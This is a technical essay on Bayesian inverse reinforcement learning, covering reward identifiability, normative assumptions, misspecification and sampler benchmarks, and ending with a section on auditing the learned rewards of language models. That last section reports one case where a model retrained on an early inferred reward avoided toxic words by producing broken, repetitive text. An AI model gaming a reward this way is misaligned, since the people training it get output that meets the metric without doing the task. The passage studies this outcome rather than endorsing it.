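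Armstrong answers that physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to finding the policy. Splitting a policy into planner and reward is a further task that would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. Kokotajlo replies that physicists also need to separate laws from initial conditions to work out what would have happened if things had started differently.

Armstrong's better answer compares the pairs to zip files. The file for (p_π, 0) unpacks into the policy and nothing else, while the file for the intended pair unpacks into the policy and a large amount of information about the person's biases. If any of that information is independent of the policy, the second file must be larger. Kokotajlo says that this assumes what it is meant to prove, because if the shortest program for the policy already runs the intended pair, the information about biases adds no length. Armstrong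 accepts that this is possible, but it would require a simple way to derive the biases from the policy, and nobody has found one.

Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture remains unproved. But his alternative works only if the shortest description of a human brain divides into a planner and a reward, and he doubts this himself. He expects a good theory of the mind to have many components, and people could disagree about which ones count as the reward. Even if the description did divide this way, the intended pair would have an advantage of at most c bits over (p_π, 0), and no observation could increase it.

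The same limit applies to the pair with both signs reversed. Kokotajlo thinks this proves too much, since anyone can add two cancelling negations to any scientific theory, and simplicity still works in science. But engineers would build the same bridge from two versions of a physical theory that differ only in this way, whereas a helper who adopts −R instead of R will work against the person.

### The assumption that excludes zero

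Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. These beliefs don't come from observation. They connect this to David Hume's argument that no description of what is implies what ought to be. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

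The expert likelihood is one of them. It counts against zero because it fixes the planner, assuming that the agent tends to do what serves its reward. Without that assumption, four steps to the Right show only that the agent goes Right, not that it wants anything. The choices can't justify the assumption, since p_π predicts them just as well. We have good reasons to make it for a commuter driving to work, but they come from what we know about commuters in general.

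Asking the person doesn't avoid the problem. Someone may say, "If I were more rational, I would be exercising now." Armstrong points out that saying this is also an action, and that the observer must assume something about the person's honesty and self-knowledge before treating the statement as evidence about the reward.

Looking inside the agent can help distinguish between possible rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites here, and both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But anyone reading the code would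 have to trust that a variable named after the cards really represents them.

A normative assumption can also be much simpler than the reward it picks out. Armstrong describes a rule that searches an agent's program for two components, one that assigns a number to each history and one that uses those numbers to choose actions. If the rule can confirm that the program works this way, it returns the first component as the reward, and otherwise it returns zero. The rule could be short even if the reward it found ran to millions of lines. It can't succeed on every program, because no general method can check what an arbitrary program does. It would return zero for a human brain, which would mean only that it had failed to find a reward. Armstrong hopes for a more elaborate rule that includes knowledge of how people work.

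### Learning the biases along with the reward

In practice, researchers make the problem manageable by considering only a few planners. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Owain Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and *hyperbolic discounting*. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward t minutes away by 1 + kt, instead of multiplying it by γ^t.

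Suppose k is 1, a pastry is worth 5 and a restaurant meal is worth 9. One bakery is three minutes from home. The restaurant is six minutes away in a different direction, and the road to it passes a second bakery after four minutes. From home, the nearer pastry is worth 5/4 = 1.25 and the meal 9/7 = 1.29, so the person sets out for the restaurant. At the second bakery, the pastry is worth 5 and the meal, now two minutes away, is worth 9/3 = 3, so the person goes into the bakery.

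No exponential discounter would do this. One who preferred the pastry would have gone to the nearer bakery, and one who preferred the meal would have kept walking. An observer who assumes exponential discounting with random mistakes has to treat one of the choices as a mistake. If the person does the same thing every evening, the repeated mistake distorts the inferred reward. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both choices with a single reward.

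Even with this extension, a reward of zero predicts the person's choices no better than chance, because it makes every option worth 0 however the person discounts. A planner that ignores the reward could still produce those choices, but no planner on the short list does so.

Other researchers have tried to learn the planner from data. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rohin Shah and colleagues in 2019 learned the planner and the reward in separate steps, and concluded that the approach faces serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising attempt that starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. This initial planner serves as the normative assumption.

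*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known, and learning directly from these examples how behaviour maps to rewards. This gets round the theorem because the known rewards, which someone has to supply, add information that behaviour doesn't contain. The method also has to assume that people plan the same way on the new tasks.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops a different assumption, that the person's policy stays fixed during observation. The paper describes its assumptions about the learner as weaker than those of earlier work, which required the person to be noisily optimal or to learn greedily.

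### How far a slightly wrong planner misleads

Any planner an observer can write down will be wrong in some respect. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors are harmless when the observer knows the person's whole policy. They count an error as harmless if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

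| The observer assumes that the person | The best policies come out right if the person in fact | The whole ranking comes out right if the person in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally, taking every best action sometimes | Does exactly that | No guarantee, even then |
| Follows the Boltzmann likelihood | Takes every action sometimes, and the best ones most often | Follows the Boltzmann likelihood, with any α |

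The Boltzmann likelihood is therefore fairly robust to wrong assumptions about how the expert chooses. A summary of the work, also called *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a person who errs at a fixed rate. An observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann choices will still find a reward with the right best policies. The guarantee fails for the person who stops at the second bakery every evening if the meal really is better for them, because they then take the worse action most often.

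An observer can tolerate a wrong α if they have unlimited data and want to rank policies. With only a short record of the expert's choices, α still affects how the zero reward compares with other rewards.

An error in the discount factor can do much more damage. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 in cell 5 and has a discount factor of 0.89, while the observer assumes 0.9. The observer may add a term 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is −1,000 times the cell's number. With a discount factor of 0.9, this term is equivalent to a reward of zero, so the enlarged reward fits as well as the plain one. With the true factor of 0.89, only 0.89Φ(s') − Φ(s) cancels, and the remaining 0.01Φ(s') subtracts 10 times the cell's number from the reward each time the agent enters a cell. The best policy under the enlarged reward is then to go Left, away from the cell that the agent wants to reach. So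 the observer needs exactly the right planner even to tell which rewards are equivalent to zero.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure such errors on a scale from 0, for two rewards that rank all policies in the same order, to 1, for opposite rewards. They prove that if either the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

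They also show that a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward, for any planner whose output changes smoothly with the reward. This can happen when rewards are near zero. With α = 1 and a reward of 0.01 in cell 5, the Boltzmann likelihood gives Right a probability of 0.504 in cell 4, compared with 0.498 for a reward of −0.01. The two rewards represent opposite goals, but an observer would need tens of thousands of choices in cell 4 to tell them apart.

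These are worst cases. In the example with the wrong discount factor, a simplicity prior would favour the plain reward over the one with the extra term, and an observer who allowed only rewards on cells couldn't add the term. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid some of these problems if the true reward remains among them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also describes slightly more encouraging experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues. A wrong model of human biases led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

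A correct model of the bias may still not be enough. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study agents such as the hyperbolic discounter on the way to the restaurant. They find that, in general, such an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal enough about its reward to identify the best policy for it.

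## What does the posterior leave undecided once zero is ruled out?

Even if the observer has the right planner and has seen enough choices to rule out a reward of zero, many other rewards fit, and some predict every choice equally well. The table compares four rewards with a reward of 1 in cell 5, for an agent that always goes Right in the corridor.

| Reward | Same choices from a faultless expert? | Same Boltzmann probabilities, with α fixed? | Same best policies in every layout? |
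|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in cell 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 in cell 5, plus 7 everywhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in cell 5, plus γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for each move from s to s' | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in cell 5 and 0.5 in cell 1 | Yes | No | No |

Multiplying a reward by a positive number, adding a constant or adding a potential term never changes which policies are best. A faultless expert's choices therefore have the same probability under the changed rewards as under the original, in any layout, and only the prior can separate them. A simplicity prior gives a reward of 1 in cell 5 a higher probability than a reward of 0.3718 there, because 1 is shorter to write. This ranking is arbitrary but mostly harmless, since the same actions are best under both rewards.

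The fourth reward matters more because it can lead to different behavior when the corridor changes. Always going Right is the only optimal policy in the original corridor as long as the reward in cell 1 is below 0.729. But if a new wall separates cells 3 and 4 while the agent is in cell 2, an agent that also likes cell 1 will go Left, while one that cares only about cell 5 has no reason to prefer either direction.

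### What the probabilities of actions reveal

Cao and colleagues ask how much ambiguity remains when the observer knows the exact probability of every action. Their expert is *entropy-regularised*, which means that it maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices at each step. Its best policy is

π(a|s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/λ)

where Q and V include the future entropy bonuses. This resembles the Boltzmann likelihood with α = 1/λ, except that the expert's Q-values allow for its own future randomness. Taking logarithms and writing Q(s, a) as the reward plus the discounted value of the next state gives

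R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s' P_a(s, s') V(s')

Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state. For each choice of V, exactly one reward produces both the observed policy and those values. In the corridor, a reward for each cell and action consists of ten numbers. The policy gives only five independent numbers, because the probabilities of Left and Right in each cell add up to 1, which leaves the five values of V free. Any two rewards that fit the policy differ by a potential term, averaged over the possible next states.

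Exact action probabilities show whether this kind of expert is indifferent, even though they leave V open. If the expert takes all actions equally often in every state, log π is constant and the formula gives only rewards that amount to zero. If it prefers an action in even one state, none of the rewards that fit amounts to zero.

The probabilities narrow down the reward further if it depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if there is a state, possibly one of the two, from which the agent can reach either in one step. If the world is deterministic, the probabilities determine the reward up to a constant if and only if chains of these links connect all the states. The corridor meets this condition because its links form the ring 1–2–4–5–3–1.

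A circular corridor of six rooms fails because every step goes between an even room and an odd one, so no link connects the two groups. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward in even rooms and subtracting 1 in odd rooms changes the agent's total by 0 if it starts in an even room and by −1 if it starts in an odd one, whatever it does. The added reward isn't constant, but like a reward of zero, it doesn't favor any action.

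### Watching the expert in several environments

The last term of the formula for R(s, a) contains the transition probabilities of the environment where the observer watched the expert. Suppose the observer swaps the effects of the corridor's two buttons. Pressing Right in cell 3 now leads to cell 2, but the reward for that press still contains V(4). The terms in V no longer cancel, so a wrong guess about V gives the wrong probabilities.

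Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their transitions or discount factors differ enough. In the corridor, swapping the buttons is enough, and so is any change in the discount factor. But a small change in the discount factor makes the result sensitive to estimation errors. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, an error in the estimated log-probabilities can grow by a factor of about 90.

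The theorem assumes that rewards depend only on states and actions. If rewards can also depend on the transition from s to s', a potential term cancels in both layouts, and only a change in the discount factor can reveal it. In Amin and Singh's experiments, where the expert makes no mistakes, the size of the reward is also undetermined because there is no λ to set it.

A deadline can replace a second environment. If the process stops after a known number of steps, with a known final payoff, the expert's choice probabilities change as the end approaches. When the reward stays the same throughout, these changes help separate immediate rewards from future ones. A result of Cao and colleagues implies that five steps are enough for an agent that starts in cell 1 of the corridor.

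In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024), the observer chooses the environments. The expert walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals and avoids squares of lava. In a single maze it would visit the same goal every time, so watching it repeatedly would never reveal the other two. The observer multiplies the likelihoods from all the mazes so far, then picks as the next maze the one where even its best policy would have the largest expected loss. In the paper's example, three mazes were enough to locate every goal and most of the lava.

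### Acting on the average reward

A helper often has to act while several rewards are still possible. Ramachandran and Amir define the loss of a policy π under R as its regret, V*(R) − V^π(R). They prove in their third theorem that the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward has the smallest expected loss.

The proof is short. For a fixed policy, V^π(R) = (I − γP_π)^(-1)R, and the matrix doesn't depend on R. The average value of the policy over the posterior is therefore its value under the average reward:

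E[V^π(R)] = (I − γP_π)^(-1) E[R] = V^π(E[R])

The optimal policy for E[R] maximises the right-hand side from every starting state. V*(R) doesn't depend on what the helper does, so the same policy also minimises the expected loss.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every p-norm, a family of ways to combine the losses from different starting states. The proof works for the sum of the losses, but the theorem can fail for other norms, such as the one that counts only the worst loss. Suppose three rewards have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. In state A, the helper must lose 1 either under the first reward or under each of the other two. In state B, it must lose 1 either under the first reward or under the second. If the helper maximises the mean reward, it chooses the smaller expected loss in each state, so it loses under the first reward in A and under the second in B. The expected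 worst loss is then 0.7. Losing under the first reward in both states would reduce it to 0.4.

Any remaining probability that the reward is zero makes no difference to a helper that follows the theorem. With three candidates and a simplicity prior, the posterior after four Rights in the corridor was 4/13 for zero, 8/13 for cell 5 and 1/13 for cells 4 and 5. The mean reward is therefore 9/13 in cell 5 and 1/13 in cell 4, and the best policy for it is always to go Right. Raising the probability of zero to 99% would shrink the mean reward but leave the best policy the same, because if the reward is zero, the agent loses nothing whatever the helper does. The probability of zero matters only if helping takes effort or resources, which the helper would then probably be wasting.

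The helper's best action depends on the sizes of the other rewards. Suppose the posterior is 90% for a goal in cell 5 and 10% for a goal in cell 1. If each goal is worth 1, the helper should go Right. If the goal in cell 1 is worth 100 instead, the mean reward is 0.9 in cell 5 and 10 in cell 1, and the helper should go Left from every cell. A faultless expert's choices contain no information about these sizes, so the prior determines which way the helper goes.

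### When the average is zero

The uniform, Gaussian and Laplace priors are all symmetric around zero, so before the expert has made any choices, the mean reward is zero and every policy is optimal for it. The mean is also zero for any posterior that gives R and −R equal weight, which could happen if the observer can't tell whether the expert is maximizing R or minimizing −R.

The posterior mean of the reward can be zero even if the agent isn't indifferent. Let R be 1 in cell 5 and −1 in cell 1, and suppose R and −R are equally probable. A helper that starts in cell 3 and always goes Right gets 8.1 under R and −8.1 under −R, which averages to 0, as it does for every other policy. The best policy for whichever reward is true would get 8.1, so every policy has an expected loss of 8.1. If the observer were sure that the agent was indifferent, the expected loss would be 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues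 choose mazes by expected loss, so their observer would keep investigating while R and −R were equally probable, but could stop if it were sure of indifference.

The average can also hide how rewards depend on each other. Bajgar and colleagues inferred rewards on a 3 × 3 grid where the expert walks to a corner with a reward of 10, which ends the process, and avoids a cell with a reward of −30. The posterior included mildly negative rewards for the corner, because the expert might go there to escape worse cells. But the corner's reward could be negative only if other cells had negative rewards too. Someone who looked only at the corner's reward might think that the expert had no interest in reaching it.

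Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider random rewards. If the reward in cell 5 is 1 or −1 with equal probability at each step, its expected value is 0. The Boltzmann likelihood depends only on expected returns, so it is the same as if the reward there were always 0. A cautious agent would still avoid cell 5, and Wu and colleagues try to recover the whole distribution of rewards from such behaviour.

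Their score penalises a reward if the expert is more likely than the learner to get a return below some level. When every reward is 0, both returns are always 0, so there is no penalty. A reward of zero therefore ties for the best score, and only the prior can count against it. The same was true of the earlier methods that didn't make the probabilities of all behaviours add up to 1.

### The average or the most probable reward?

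Choi and Kim prefer the most probable reward to the posterior mean because the mean averages in rewards that contradict the expert. In their five-state chain, the best policy for the mean reward disagreed with the expert in one state under a Gaussian prior and in two under a uniform prior.

The larger experiments also mostly favour the most probable reward. On four versions of a grid problem, it led to smaller losses than the posterior mean in every version with a Gaussian prior and in three of the four with a uniform prior. In a car race with 3,150 states, an expert that liked high speed reached the goal in 20.4 steps on average. The policy from the most probable reward took 24.8 steps, and the policy from the mean took 33.0. Both methods put the expert's weight on speed too high, at 0.29 and 0.32, when the true weight was 0.10.

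Ramachandran and Amir's theorem implies that no other rule can have a smaller loss than the posterior mean, on average over many problems, if the prior and likelihood are correct and the sampler is accurate. The mean's poorer results here must therefore come from a wrong assumption, inaccurate sampling or chance. One likely cause is that the simulated experts made fewer mistakes than the Boltzmann likelihood predicts. The posterior would then give too much weight to rewards that don't fit their choices, and a higher α would reduce that weight.

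One weakness of choosing the most probable reward is that the choice depends on how the observer describes the candidates. When Bajgar and colleagues switch from rewards to Q-values, they have to multiply the probability density by a factor that depends on the optimal policy. The highest point of the density can therefore move to a different reward, even though the observer's beliefs haven't changed.

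### Choosing a reward for a new environment

If the observer can't collect more evidence, it still has to choose among rewards that recommend different actions in a new environment. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) divide existing methods into those that pick any reward that fits, those that plan for the worst reward that fits, and those that average over the rewards that fit. They prefer averaging, but show that a uniform prior on rewards favours some policies over others. In an extreme case from the corridor, rewards drawn at random for its cells never make the pacing policy optimal.

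An alternative prior limits the size of values and of the losses from single actions, rather than the size of rewards, so all deterministic policies get equal weight. Averaging the rewards that fit a faultless expert's choices, then rescaling, gives the behaviour-copying reward, which is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for every other action there.

To see why, write any reward that makes the expert's policy optimal as

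R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s' P_a(s, s') V(s') − L(s, a)

where L(s, a) is the loss from taking action a once, and is 0 for the expert's action. Positive and negative values of V are equally likely under the prior, so the first two terms average to 0. The losses average to the same positive number for every other action. For an entropy-regularised expert, the average is log π(a|s), which is Cao and colleagues' formula with V set to 0 and λ to 1.

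Lazzati and Metelli tested this reward on a 10 × 10 grid, where their expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. When they reversed the directions of the movement buttons, the policy for the average reward imitated the expert's button presses instead of heading for the same place. In the corridor with swapped buttons, that policy would also keep pressing Right and end up in cell 1. A simplicity prior that favours a goal in cell 5 over "likes pressing Right" would send the helper to cell 5.

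Lazzati and Metelli present their prior as a mathematical tool for an observer with no other information, and don't claim that experts' rewards follow it. Repeating the expert's actions may be sensible for such an observer, but inferring a destination from them requires preferring some rewards to others in advance.

### Tests of the algorithms

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, *PolicyWalk*, starts from a random reward and repeatedly proposes a small change to it. It always accepts a change that makes the reward more probable and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable, so over time it visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. In their 2007 tests on random problems, the true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution, but the observer used a uniform prior. PolicyWalk recovered more accurate rewards than Ng and Russell's programme and led to policies that lost less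 value. The tests are now mainly of historical interest because they compared PolicyWalk only with that programme.

PolicyWalk is slow because a change in the reward can change the optimal policy, which the sampler then has to work out again. *ValueWalk*, the sampler that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, proposes Q-values instead and calculates the reward from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s' P_a(s, s') max_b Q(s', b)

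This needs no planning. The table shows how many seconds each sampler took to produce the equivalent of one independent sample. The improved PolicyWalk uses ValueWalk's more efficient way of proposing changes.

| Sampler | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246.4 |
| Improved PolicyWalk | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

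Even ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours on simulated control tasks such as landing a spacecraft. *Variational* methods are faster because they fit a distribution with a simple shape to the posterior instead of sampling from it. One of them, AVRIL, which Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar published in 2021, needed 1 to 5 minutes. But AVRIL keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values, which makes it overconfident. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that a variational method's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing what to ask the expert next.

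*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces QVIRL, which keeps a distribution over Q-values as well. The test used 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five five-step demonstrations on each. In the next table, a return of 0 is what a random policy gets under the true reward, and 100 is the best possible. The last column averages the return over the rewards in ValueWalk's posterior. Each of the first three rows uses the optimal policy for that method's mean reward.

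| Method or policy | States whose true reward is inside the 90% interval | Return by the true reward | Return averaged over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 | 112.1 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 | 106.4 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 | 5.4 |
| Truly optimal policy | – | 100 | 64.0 |
| Random policy | – | 0 | 5.4 |

The last column illustrates Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. ValueWalk's policy has a higher average value over the posterior than the truly optimal policy, but a lower value under the true reward. The demonstrations cover at most 25 of the 64 states, and the truly optimal policy passes through uncovered states that look risky to an observer who doesn't know their rewards.

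An observer who believed the reward was zero and broke ties evenly would follow the random policy. AVRIL did worse than the random policy, so acting on a badly inferred reward can be worse than assuming that the expert wants nothing. But these tests don't show whether any of the methods can recognise an indifferent expert, because every simulated expert had a goal and the priors gave a reward of exactly zero no probability.

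QVIRL can also learn from the raw pixels of video games. With 20 demonstrations per game, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method that produces a single estimate rather than a posterior, scored 20.0 and 740.

### Inferring the rewards of language models

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, often with a reward learned from people's judgements. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning as a way to study such rewards, which are otherwise hard to inspect. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply the Bayesian version. They trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' output.

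For each prompt, they paired a completion o⁺ from the trained model with a completion o⁻ from the original one. The reward is a weighted sum θ · φ(o) of features of the text, and the probability that o⁺ is the preferred completion is

1 / (1 + exp(−αθ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]))

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options. If all the weights are zero, the choice in every pair has probability 1/2 and one bit of surprise, just like a choice between Left and Right in the corridor. A constant reward gives the same result because it cancels in the difference between the two options.

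Bou and colleagues compare their inferred rewards with the true reward and with each other, but their main experiments include no zero or constant reward as a baseline. Their accuracy figures still allow a rough comparison with zero. When they repeated the experiment with models trained to be helpful, the inferred reward for the larger of two models was higher for the trained model's completion in 72.9% of pairs. A zero reward would be right half the time. An observer who gave each of these predictions a probability of 72.9% would score about 0.16 bits per pair better than one who assumed a zero reward, or about 160 bits better over a thousand pairs.

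Their main measure of progress, how much the posterior shrinks, isn't evidence against zero. Each pair narrows the posterior by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that o⁺ is preferred, and this amount is largest when p is 1/2. So if a coin toss had decided which completion in each pair counted as the expert's, the posterior would still shrink, and it would settle around zero.

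Bou and colleagues also used the posterior's mean reward to retrain the original model. They had split the data into five rounds and updated the posterior after each. The mean reward from the first round led the model to avoid toxic words by producing broken, repetitive text. The rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. This training penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, so a reward of zero would leave it unchanged. The original model's toxicity is therefore the baseline for a zero reward, and the later rewards brought toxicity clearly below it.

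A direct test would be to take both completions in every pair from the original model and label one at random as the expert's. The inferred weights should then stay close to zero, and accuracy on new pairs should be about 50%. If the method inferred a reward with high confidence from such data, its findings about the trained models would be much less convincing.
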